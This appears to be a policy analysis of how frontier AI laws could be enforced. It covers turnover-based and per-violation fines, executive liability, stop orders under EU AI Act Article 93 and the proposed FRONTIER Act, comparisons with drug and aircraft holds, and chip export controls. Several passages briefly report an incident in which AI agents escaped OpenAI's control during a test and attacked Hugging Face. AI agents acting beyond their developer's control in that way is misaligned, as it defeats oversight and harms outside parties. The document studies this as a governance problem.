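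Legislators can keep a fine from depending on how violations are counted by linking it to a sum of money, such as the value of a transaction. The maximum civil fine under American export controls is $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the government raises the $300,000 figure each year for inflation. Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, made 56 unlawful shipments worth about $126 million in total, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). At $300,000 each, the maximum would have been $16.8 million. Twice the value was $252 million, and it would have been the same if the company had sent everything in five shipments.

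An AI law could similarly set the maximum fine at twice the cost of the training run. A developer that rented $1 billion of computing power for an unreported run would then face a fine of up to $2 billion, regardless of how many forms it had failed to file.

### When an export violation is a crime

Regulators can impose a civil fine for breaking export controls without proving intent, but for a criminal conviction under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, prosecutors must show that the person acted "willfully". American courts generally take this to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it violated.

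The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. A convicted person also forfeits the proceeds and any property used in the crime, and the Secretary of Commerce can bar that person from exporting for up to ten years. The ban can extend to affiliated companies, which makes it harder for an offender to start again under another name.

People and companies other than the exporter, such as brokers, freight companies, lenders and technicians, can be guilty if they deal with goods that they know someone is exporting illegally. Attempts, conspiracies and false statements to officials are also crimes. This broad reach is useful against chip smugglers, who often work through several intermediaries.

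Companies can also be criminally liable. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to selling its products to a Chinese military university without a licence. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes unusually clear evidence that the company knew who it was selling to. Cadence's export control officer emailed staff on the day in February 2015 when the United States added the university to its restricted list. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters and an alias in English, because the subject was "too sensitive". Exports to the alias continued until September 2020.

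Cadence's Chinese employees hid the real customer from the company's compliance staff. The company was still liable, because American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. The Justice Department announced no charges against individual employees.

The unlawful sales were worth $45.3 million, according to the research firm Kharon, and Cadence had to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. The criminal part came to nearly $118 million, far above the $1 million fine in the export statute, because a general federal rule allows a fine of twice what the offender gained. Twice $45.3 million, less a 20 percent reduction for Cadence's partial cooperation, is $72.5 million. Forfeiture of the original $45.3 million brings the total to $117.8 million.

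Applied Materials settled a civil case in February 2026 over unlicensed shipments of equipment to China through its Korean subsidiary in 2021 and 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) reports that the company paid the legal maximum and agreed to audits of its export controls. The executives responsible no longer work there. If the company breaks the agreement, it could lose its right to export for three years, according to Supply Chain Dive.

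These fines are a strong deterrent because they are large relative to the sales. A company that earns a 40 percent profit on an illegal sale and risks a fine of twice the sale price will lose money on average if the authorities catch more than one such sale in five. But the authorities do not always demand the maximum. The bureau imposed its largest fine ever, $300 million, in 2023 on the disk-drive maker Seagate for sales of about $1.1 billion to the Chinese company Huawei. The maximum would have been about $2.2 billion.

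### Personal liability of managers

If only the company pays the fine, an executive can earn a bonus for breaking a rule and leave before it is due. Applied Materials paid its fine about four years after its shipments. Financial regulators have dealt with this problem by making managers personally responsible.

Since 2016, every senior manager of a British bank has had a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area they are responsible for, the regulator can fine them or ban them from the industry for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator does not have to prove that the manager intended the violation. A senior manager can be sent to prison, for up to seven years, only if their reckless decision causes the bank to fail.

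The regulators can also fine managers for their own conduct. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. A similar rule would be useful in AI, where regulators depend heavily on employees to report problems.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. Wilfully certifying a false report carries up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Certification makes knowledge easier to prove, since an executive who has signed a report cannot easily claim to have been unaware of its contents.

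SB 53's penalties apply to the developer, and no executive has to sign a statement that the company followed its safety framework. Florida is suing under other laws to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to the public from ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General. The suit is civil, so Altman could be ordered to pay money but not sent to prison.

The British approach would work better for regulating AI developers than broad criminal liability. It doesn't require proof of intent, which is hard to find when a model fails because several teams each overlooked something. It works only if the statements of responsibility reflect who makes the decisions. Otherwise, the company will have a junior safety manager take the blame for a launch date the chief executive chose.

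### Whether a low fine becomes a price

Critics of low caps on fines argue that companies will treat the fines as a fee. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found this effect at Israeli day-care centres. Six of the ten centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have concluded that they were paying for extra care and no longer needed to feel guilty.

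Defenders of SB 53 can reply that most of its duties are cheap. Writing and publishing a safety report probably costs a large developer less than $1 million, so it gains little by refusing. A lawsuit also brings bad publicity and forces the company to hand over internal documents, which may worry it more than the penalty.

This reply is convincing for paperwork but much less so for an incident report that might delay a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It also fails when a developer wants to skip a long series of tests it promised in its framework so that it can catch up with a rival. New York's higher maximum for repeated violations helps a little, but $3 million is still a small sum for a company of that size.

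### Fines based on turnover

A company can less easily treat a fine as a fee when it is a percentage of turnover, because the fine grows with the company. The main objection is that turnover measures neither the harm done nor the company's gain, so a group with a large advertising business might face a ruinous fine for a minor lapse in a small AI project. However, 3 percent is only a ceiling, and Article 101 requires the Commission to keep each fine proportionate.

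The Commission had announced no fine under Article 101 by early December 2026, so the best evidence on how such ceilings work comes from European data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Ireland's regulator imposed the largest fine so far, €1.2 billion, on Meta, the owner of Facebook, in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. That was about 1.1 percent of Meta's revenue in the previous year, just over a quarter of the maximum.

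The law firm DLA Piper counted about €7.1 billion in fines across Europe up to January 2026. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, imposed about €4 billion of this but had by then collected only about €20 million, or half a percent. The Irish regulator cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it or the company's appeal has failed, and companies appealed against nearly all the large ones. WhatsApp, for example, was still fighting its 2021 fine of €225 million in court more than three years later.

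If the Commission fined Alphabet a quarter of the AI Act's maximum, the fine would still be $3 billion, 3,000 times California's maximum for one violation. Collecting it should be easier than collecting fines in Ireland. An appeal to the Court of Justice does not suspend a Commission fine unless the court orders it, and in competition cases companies usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The procedural rules for the AI Act give the Commission five years to collect after a fine becomes final. Many of the Irish fines may eventually be paid in full, so the delay there weakens deterrence mostly by letting companies keep the money for years.

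### Criminal liability and candid reporting

The strongest objection to criminal penalties is that they could make companies hide problems. An engineer who might go to prison over a failed safety test has good reason not to record the result, and the company's lawyers will advise silence. This matters a great deal for SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as partly meant to collect evidence about risks from the companies that hold much of the expertise.

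Supporters of criminal liability reply that honest mistakes are not crimes under a law that requires wilful conduct. Prosecutors can also be more lenient with companies that report their own violations. The export-control statute allows lower civil fines for companies that help to disclose a violation, and Cadence would probably have paid less if it had reported its own sales.

Under a long-standing American aviation programme, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a civil penalty or a suspended licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

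These assurances reduce the fear of reporting but do not remove it, because an engineer cannot be sure how a prosecutor will interpret an ambiguous email. Criminal liability is easier to justify for lying to a regulator or destroying test results than for a failed test. People who commit those offences are already hiding something, so punishing them does little to discourage honest reports.

Civil fines can discourage candour too. Precise promises in a developer's safety framework are easier to break than vague ones, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise as little as SB 53 allows. Minimum standards for a framework's contents would limit this, as would a lower penalty for a company that reports its own lapse before anyone else discovers it.

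## Orders to stop, restrict or withdraw

A stop order is a binding decision that a company must halt, restrict or withdraw a model or an activity. Regulators need stop orders for harms that money does little to repair, because a fine does not take a model out of use. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people may have copies before a court settles the penalty. If the model helps one of them make a pathogen, the fine will be of little use to the people who fall ill.

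A stop order can halt a training run, bar a company from using a finished model internally, block a release, or take a model off the market. An early order prevents more harm, but officials have less evidence to base it on because they can't test a model before it exists. Internal use is easy to overlook, but it can also cause harm. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came out of a test inside OpenAI.

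American law so far provides few ways to order an AI developer to stop, restrict or withdraw a system. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 does not let any official order a halt at any stage. An injunction under older laws, such as the one California is seeking against OpenAI, could in principle cover anything from training to sale, but a judge must grant it.

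### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 is among the powers that the European Commission gained in August 2026. It lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to take any of these measures:

- comply with the basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy
- reduce a systemic risk
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

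Withdrawal ends further supply of a product. Recall goes further and aims to get the product back from those who already have it, or to disable it. The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the article requires only that a withdrawal or recall be "necessary and appropriate". The harshest measure oddly has the lightest condition, although EU courts would still expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. The Commission must also give the provider at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

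The Commission can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. If the provider offers to reduce the risk during it, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Most cases will probably end this way, because the company avoids a public recall and the Commission doesn't have to defend one in court.

Article 93 is strongest against a model that is already on sale and runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch off European access. It is much weaker against a model with published weights, since nobody can recall the copies. It also does little about models still in development, because the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research and development before they reach the market. Providers have a duty to reduce risks from a model's development, so the Commission might demand safeguards during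 training, but Article 93 contains no express power to halt a training run.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

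The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

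The secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Normally the secretary first warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.

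To extend the stop, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. One provisional order and one final order could together halt a project for 135 days.

Unless the developer raises a constitutional claim, no court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, so for up to six weeks only the department that issued the order can lift it. At the hearing, the secretary must show "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define, to an officer whom the secretary may appoint. A judge can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

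Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, which the largest companies could afford; it is less than 1 percent of Alphabet's daily revenue. The other sanctions are harder to ignore. A court must order compliance once the government shows a violation, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison. The order also covers modified versions of the model, later models trained largely on its outputs, and outsiders who knowingly help to evade it, possibly including a compute provider that keeps the chips running.

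Under the bill, the secretary's power to stop a training run would be stronger than the secretary's ability to detect one. Developers would have to register with the Commerce Department but not announce individual runs. Officials would depend on incident reports due within 72 hours, quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and licensed auditors, who would have to report on the largest developers at least every six months. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the secretary.

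The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer ordered to halt a run in its first week could argue that no frontier model exists yet. But the bill also refers to developers that have "initiated the training" of such a model, which suggests that its drafters meant to include unfinished runs.

The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that under the bill officials "can see a lot, but still only act on large events". After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report that it had lost control of its agents, even though nobody was hurt. But to suspend the tests, the secretary would have had to find that they risked mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The secretary might have been able to justify that finding, because hundreds of agents were loose on the internet, but the attack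 itself came nowhere near either threshold. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on the containment of models because of the incident, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### The other American proposals

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a bill that would put a "duty of care" on developers, requiring them to design products that prevent catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. A Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof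 of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The draft would therefore move part of the burden of proof onto companies.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the decision to the Department of Homeland Security, which would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers would also have to build the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). This requirement is sensible whoever gives the order, because a company that has never practised a shutdown may need days to carry one out.

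Anthropic has also circulated a draft. Its thresholds resemble those of the FRONTIER Act, but the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model.

| Proposal | What triggers a stop | Who decides first | What the government must show | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Adequate evidence, at a hearing after the order | Immediate, for up to 45 days, then 90 at a time |
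| Senate draft | A model the government deems unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in court | Not agreed | Not agreed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system that could cause catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security | The department's own judgement of the danger | On the department's order |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Proof that satisfies the court | When the court rules |

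Other bills would give officials access to a model before its public release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The fine would be at least $100,000 for each day that a non-compliant model remained available. The text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) defines a frontier model by its performance at dangerous tasks rather than by training compute, so a developer could not avoid the rules by staying just under a compute threshold. However, this definition would leave more room for argument about which models count. A later bill by Warner and Senator Brian Schatz provides for a 45-day access period, also with daily penalties.

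Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under a bill by Moran, summarised in PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, developers that fail to report dangerous behaviour within seven days would face penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counted as a new violation. The FRONTIER Act uses the same daily count for ordinary violations, with penalties of up to $1 million each. A daily count makes a long delay many violations, whereas SB 53 leaves open whether it is one or many.

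### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

In June Anthropic called for a government power to stop dangerous releases, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It later objected when Senate negotiators proposed giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, as reported in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*, a summary of Punchbowl News reporting. According to the same summary, Anthropic pushed for developers to publicly disclose their systems' risks, so it was not simply trying to weaken the bill.

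Politico published the company's draft on October 16. The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. The main differences are that evaluators would only need to register with the Commerce Department, rather than hold a revocable licence, and that officials would have to prove to a court that a catastrophe was imminent before they could block anything.

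Anthropic replied that the draft sets out the framework it has promoted since June and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. The company conceded that the clause overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the clause.

Delay is the smaller problem with having to go to court first, because a federal judge can grant a temporary order within a day when the danger is plain. It is harder to prove that a danger is imminent from test results that specialists dispute. However, Anthropic has reason to distrust officials who can act without a court's approval. When it published its framework, it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. Court review would give some protection against a government that used a safety power to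 punish a company it disliked.

### State laws and the state of the bills

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas that form the core of SB 53: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It is unclear whether duties a state enacted before the federal law would count as "new", though developers would argue that they do.

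States would keep their general laws, so California could still sue OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law. State attorneys general who opt in could also sue under the federal act and claim its daily penalties. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the bill's predecessor, described broad override of state law as Trahan's concession in return for real federal duties. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic opposed any override unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. The Senate draft would also displace state laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

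None of these bills has become law. The record in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) ends on July 23, when the House received the bill and referred it to two committees. In September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected the Senate draft as early as the following week. By the end of the month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. President Trump had meanwhile said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

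Until Congress acts, a federal official who wants to delay a release depends largely on the developer's goodwill. The voluntary accord of September 2026 does not change this, because officials cannot enforce it with a stop order. A developer that publicly promised to hold back a dangerous model and then released it could still face a deception case, but the case would come too late to prevent the release.

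### How clinical holds work

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had the kind of power these bills propose. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the agency its laboratory results, manufacturing details and plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which it can also do at any later point.

Under a full hold, the company may not give the drug to new patients and must take current patients off it, unless the FDA decides that stopping would harm them. A partial hold might forbid only the highest dose. The FDA usually tries to settle its concerns with the company first, but it need not if patients are in immediate and serious danger. It can give the order by telephone and then has 30 days to explain it in writing.

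The FDA can put a drug trial on hold if patients would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. The second ground puts most of the burden of proof on the company, because the FDA does not have to show that the drug is dangerous. After a hold, the company must answer every point the FDA raised, and the trial cannot resume until the FDA agrees.

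The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan for testing AI models before release in which the government's evaluator cannot block a model and the developer may release it if the tests overrun. The FDA's 30-day limit also lets an applicant go ahead if the agency doesn't respond in time, but FDA reviewers can refuse permission, and a poor application gives them grounds to do so. An AI evaluator without that power would matter only to the extent that its staff could keep up with the developers.

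The power is much weaker once a product is on sale. In July 2025, after three patients had died following treatment with gene therapies from the company Sarepta, the FDA halted several of the company's trials and asked it to stop shipping Elevidys, which was already on sale. Sarepta at first refused to stop all shipments, and the FDA would have had to suspend the product's licence to force it to. The company agreed three days later. A week after that, the FDA recommended that deliveries resume for patients who could still walk.

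### Grounding aircraft

In aviation, the burden of proof shifts between the manufacturer and the regulator. A manufacturer must show that a new type of aircraft meets safety standards before it can carry passengers. After that, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find an unsafe condition before it can ground the type, although in an emergency it can act immediately and hear objections afterwards. Once the type is grounded, the manufacturer must show that it has fixed the fault.

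The Boeing 737 MAX shows that waiting for proof can be deadly. The first crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault but let the aircraft keep flying, even though it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and Europe the day after, while the FAA still saw "no basis" for doing so. The FAA grounded it on March 13, when satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes. US airlines could not fly it again until November 2020.

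The FAA moved faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Although nobody died, the agency grounded 171 aircraft the next day, before anyone knew the cause. Most were back in service within about a month. Grounding them unnecessarily would have meant some weeks of cancelled flights, but waiting could have led to the loss of another aircraft.

| | Before first use | To impose a stop | To end a stop |
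|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Company supplies enough evidence to judge the risk | FDA identifies a risk or a lack of information | Company satisfies the FDA |
| Aircraft | Manufacturer shows that the design meets the standards | FAA finds an unsafe condition | Manufacturer shows that it has fixed the fault |
| AI under the FRONTIER Act | No approval needed | Secretary determines that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Order lapses unless the secretary makes a new finding |

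The AI bill differs most from the other regimes in the last column. If the evidence remains unclear after 90 days, a drug stays on hold and an aircraft stays on the ground, but an AI project resumes unless the secretary again finds an imminent catastrophic risk. There is a case for this rule, because regulators know far better what makes a drug or aircraft safe than what makes a model safe. Without agreed tests, a developer could struggle for years to prove safety to an official. But the rule also gives developers a reason to leave the evidence unclear.

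### Stopping too much or too little

Officials can stop a project that was safe, or let a dangerous one continue. Let q be the probability that the project is dangerous, given the evidence, S the cost of stopping a safe project, and D the cost of letting a dangerous one run. Stopping is the better choice when

q > S / (S + D)

Suppose a 90-day halt costs a developer and its customers $1 billion. If the feared accident would also cost $1 billion, roughly the lowest property damage the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic, officials should act only if the accident is more likely than not. If it would cost $99 billion, a probability just above 1 percent is enough. The word "imminent" in the bills fits this calculation badly because it concerns how soon the harm will come. A grave and probable danger six months away might not qualify, even though that may be the best time to stop it.

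The standard of proof decides which mistake officials make more often. Imagine 100 projects that have raised concern, of which ten are dangerous:

| Evidence of danger | Dangerous projects | Safe projects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 1 |
| Moderate | 4 | 12 |
| Weak | 2 | 77 |

If officials must show that danger is more likely than not, they can act only on strong evidence. In an example with ten dangerous projects, they would stop four of them and one safe project, and let the other six dangerous ones continue. If a one-in-five chance of danger is enough, they can also act on moderate evidence and stop sixteen more projects, four of them dangerous. They would then miss only two dangerous projects but wrongly stop thirteen safe ones. The lower standard is better if letting a dangerous project run does more than three times as much harm as stopping a safe one, because it stops twelve more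 safe projects to catch four more dangerous ones.

Better evidence makes both mistakes less likely by moving projects out of the middle row. This is the best argument for giving officials access to a model weeks before release, whatever powers they have afterwards. Allowing officials to impose a hold for lack of information is also useful because it gives the company a reason to produce that evidence.

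Short orders help too, because they make a mistaken stop cheaper. If a mistaken 45-day halt costs $250 million and the accident would cost $1 billion, officials should act when the probability of an accident is above 20 percent. For a year-long halt that costs $2 billion, the threshold is 67 percent. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this logic by accepting a preliminary determination for the first 45 days and requiring full findings after that. In a close race, though, 45 days may be enough for the halted developer to lose its lead, and the order will have made matters worse if a less careful rival moves ahead.

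Officials also have their own reasons to prefer one mistake to the other. People have long accused drug regulators of being too cautious because a harmful drug produces identifiable victims, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know it. With AI, officials may be pushed towards too little caution. A developer ordered to stop will complain loudly and warn that China is catching up, and nobody can point to a disaster that the order prevented. The FRONTIER Act adds slightly to this pressure, because the secretary must notify Congress of every emergency order within three days but does not have to explain a decision not to act on an auditor's warning.

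## Cutting off the supply of chips

A developer that defies a stop order can keep training models as long as it has chips. A government can make it harder to get more by regulating the companies that sell them. So far, governments have used this power mainly against foreign buyers, for reasons of national security rather than AI safety. American controls on chip exports to China are the largest example, and the smuggling prosecutions that followed provide much of the public evidence on how well such cut-offs work.

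### Licences, lists and inspections

Before sending an advanced AI chip, alone or inside a server, to a controlled destination, a company must get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency in the US Commerce Department. Whether it needs one can depend on the chip's performance, the country, the buyer and the intended use. Reselling the chip later can require a licence too, even within the same country. The requirement also depends on who owns the buyer, so a chip sent to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needs a licence just as one sent to Shanghai does.

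Many of these chips come from Taiwan and may never pass through the United States, but the American government claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Its version of this rule for AI chips applies worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The bureau also keeps lists of barred buyers, the best known of which is the Entity List. A seller needs a licence to send a listed company even goods that other companies in the same country can buy freely, and the bureau usually refuses to grant one. The bureau can list a company without a criminal conviction, so listing is much faster than prosecution. But because the list identifies buyers by name, a barred buyer can get around it by setting up a new company or using someone else's.

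Officials cannot examine every shipment, so the law leaves much of the checking to sellers. A seller breaks the rules if it ships goods that it knows, or has strong reason to believe, will end up with a barred buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, directs chip exporters, chip factories and data centres to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. Nvidia also keeps its own do-not-ship list.

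After delivery, American officers can visit the buyer to check whether the chips are there. But unless the chips have built-in location verification, they could be moved the next day without the officers knowing.

### Few makers, many resellers

A government can stop most of the supply of AI chips if it has authority over Nvidia, TSMC and the three companies that make almost all of the special memory these chips need: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

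Even there, a barred buyer can obtain chips. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from Huawei and found a part made by TSMC, although American rules had cut the Chinese company off from TSMC's advanced production since 2020. The part matched one that TSMC was making for another Chinese designer, Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any dealings with Huawei. The United States has since required factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless its designer is approved or they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to show that a chip is not restricted, according to Morrison Foerster.

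After chips leave the factory, server makers, distributors and data-centre companies in dozens of countries buy and resell them. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". Huang has an obvious interest in saying so, but the indictments describe much the same pattern, in which Nvidia sold the chips to an American server maker in an ordinary sale and they were diverted one or two sales later.

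### No such penalty for a domestic developer

None of the main AI safety laws lets a regulator bar a domestic developer from buying chips; that power exists only in trade controls. The European enforcement powers apply only to providers of models, and California and New York rely on civil penalties.

American trade law allows the government to take away a domestic company's right to export, but a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is not an export. A closer precedent is in China, where the internet regulator told the country's largest technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, according to the Financial Times. The purpose was to promote Chinese chips, but the order shows that a state can halt domestic purchases by instructing a few large buyers.

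A legislature that wanted this penalty could copy most of the export control system: a list of barred developers, a duty on sellers to check it, and a rule that covers subsidiaries. But an order to Nvidia would hardly affect Google, which relies mostly on chips it designs itself. To cut off Google, the regulator would need authority over the manufacturer, TSMC, which is outside the jurisdiction of both California and the European Union.

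### What a cut-off leaves in place

A ban on chip sales leaves a developer with the chips it already owns, so it doesn't stop a training run in progress. If a developer with 100,000 H100s is in the first week of a 29-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP when a regulator bars it from buying more chips, it can still finish the run about three weeks later and complete about eleven more like it within the year.

The ban works by letting rivals pull ahead. Suppose the barred developer and a rival start with chip fleets of the same size, and the rival doubles its fleet every year. After t years, the rival's fleet is 2ᵗ times as large as the barred developer's.

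| Years after the ban | Barred developer's chips | Rival's chips | Relative size of fleet | Total computation since the ban, relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1/2 | 69% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1/4 | 46% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 800,000 | 1/8 | 30% |

The last column falls more slowly because the rival's new chips arrive during the year and have had less time to run. That column is the better guide to the first year, when the barred developer has still done more than two thirds as much computation as its rival.

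The threat of a ban might deter a company whose investors expect growth, since falling to a quarter of a competitor's size in two years could ruin it. But the ban does little to keep a developer from reaching a fixed level of ability. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, 100,000 chips can do after one year what would have taken 300,000 at the start.

Advance warning weakens a ban further, because developers can stock up before it takes effect. Goods already in transit may also get through. The November rule, for example, exempts some of these shipments for 30 days.

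### The Super Micro and Megaspeed case

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user, then sent large numbers of them to China.

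The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. According to the March announcement, servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often say that $2.5 billion worth was diverted, but prosecutors have not yet proved that.

On December 8, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao, and tied the case to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses Shao, Liaw and Chang of diverting servers for Megaspeed, its customers and others. Some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to a prosecutor quoted in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

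Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, Super Micro or Nvidia. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals", according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

So far, only Sun's guilt is established. He pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. If Shao is in China, as the Associated Press reports, he may never stand trial.

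Sellers acted against Megaspeed well before prosecutors did. Super Micro's compliance staff blocked it in late February 2025, and Nvidia put it on its own list that June. Commerce and Justice Department officials say they had been investigating it since 2024, but the first charges that mention it came 21 months after Super Micro blocked it.

If the prosecutors are right, though, the block was easy to get around, because a compliance department can do little when a co-founder and board member like Liaw helps the customer. They allege that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers and told him that the real buyer was Megaspeed, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

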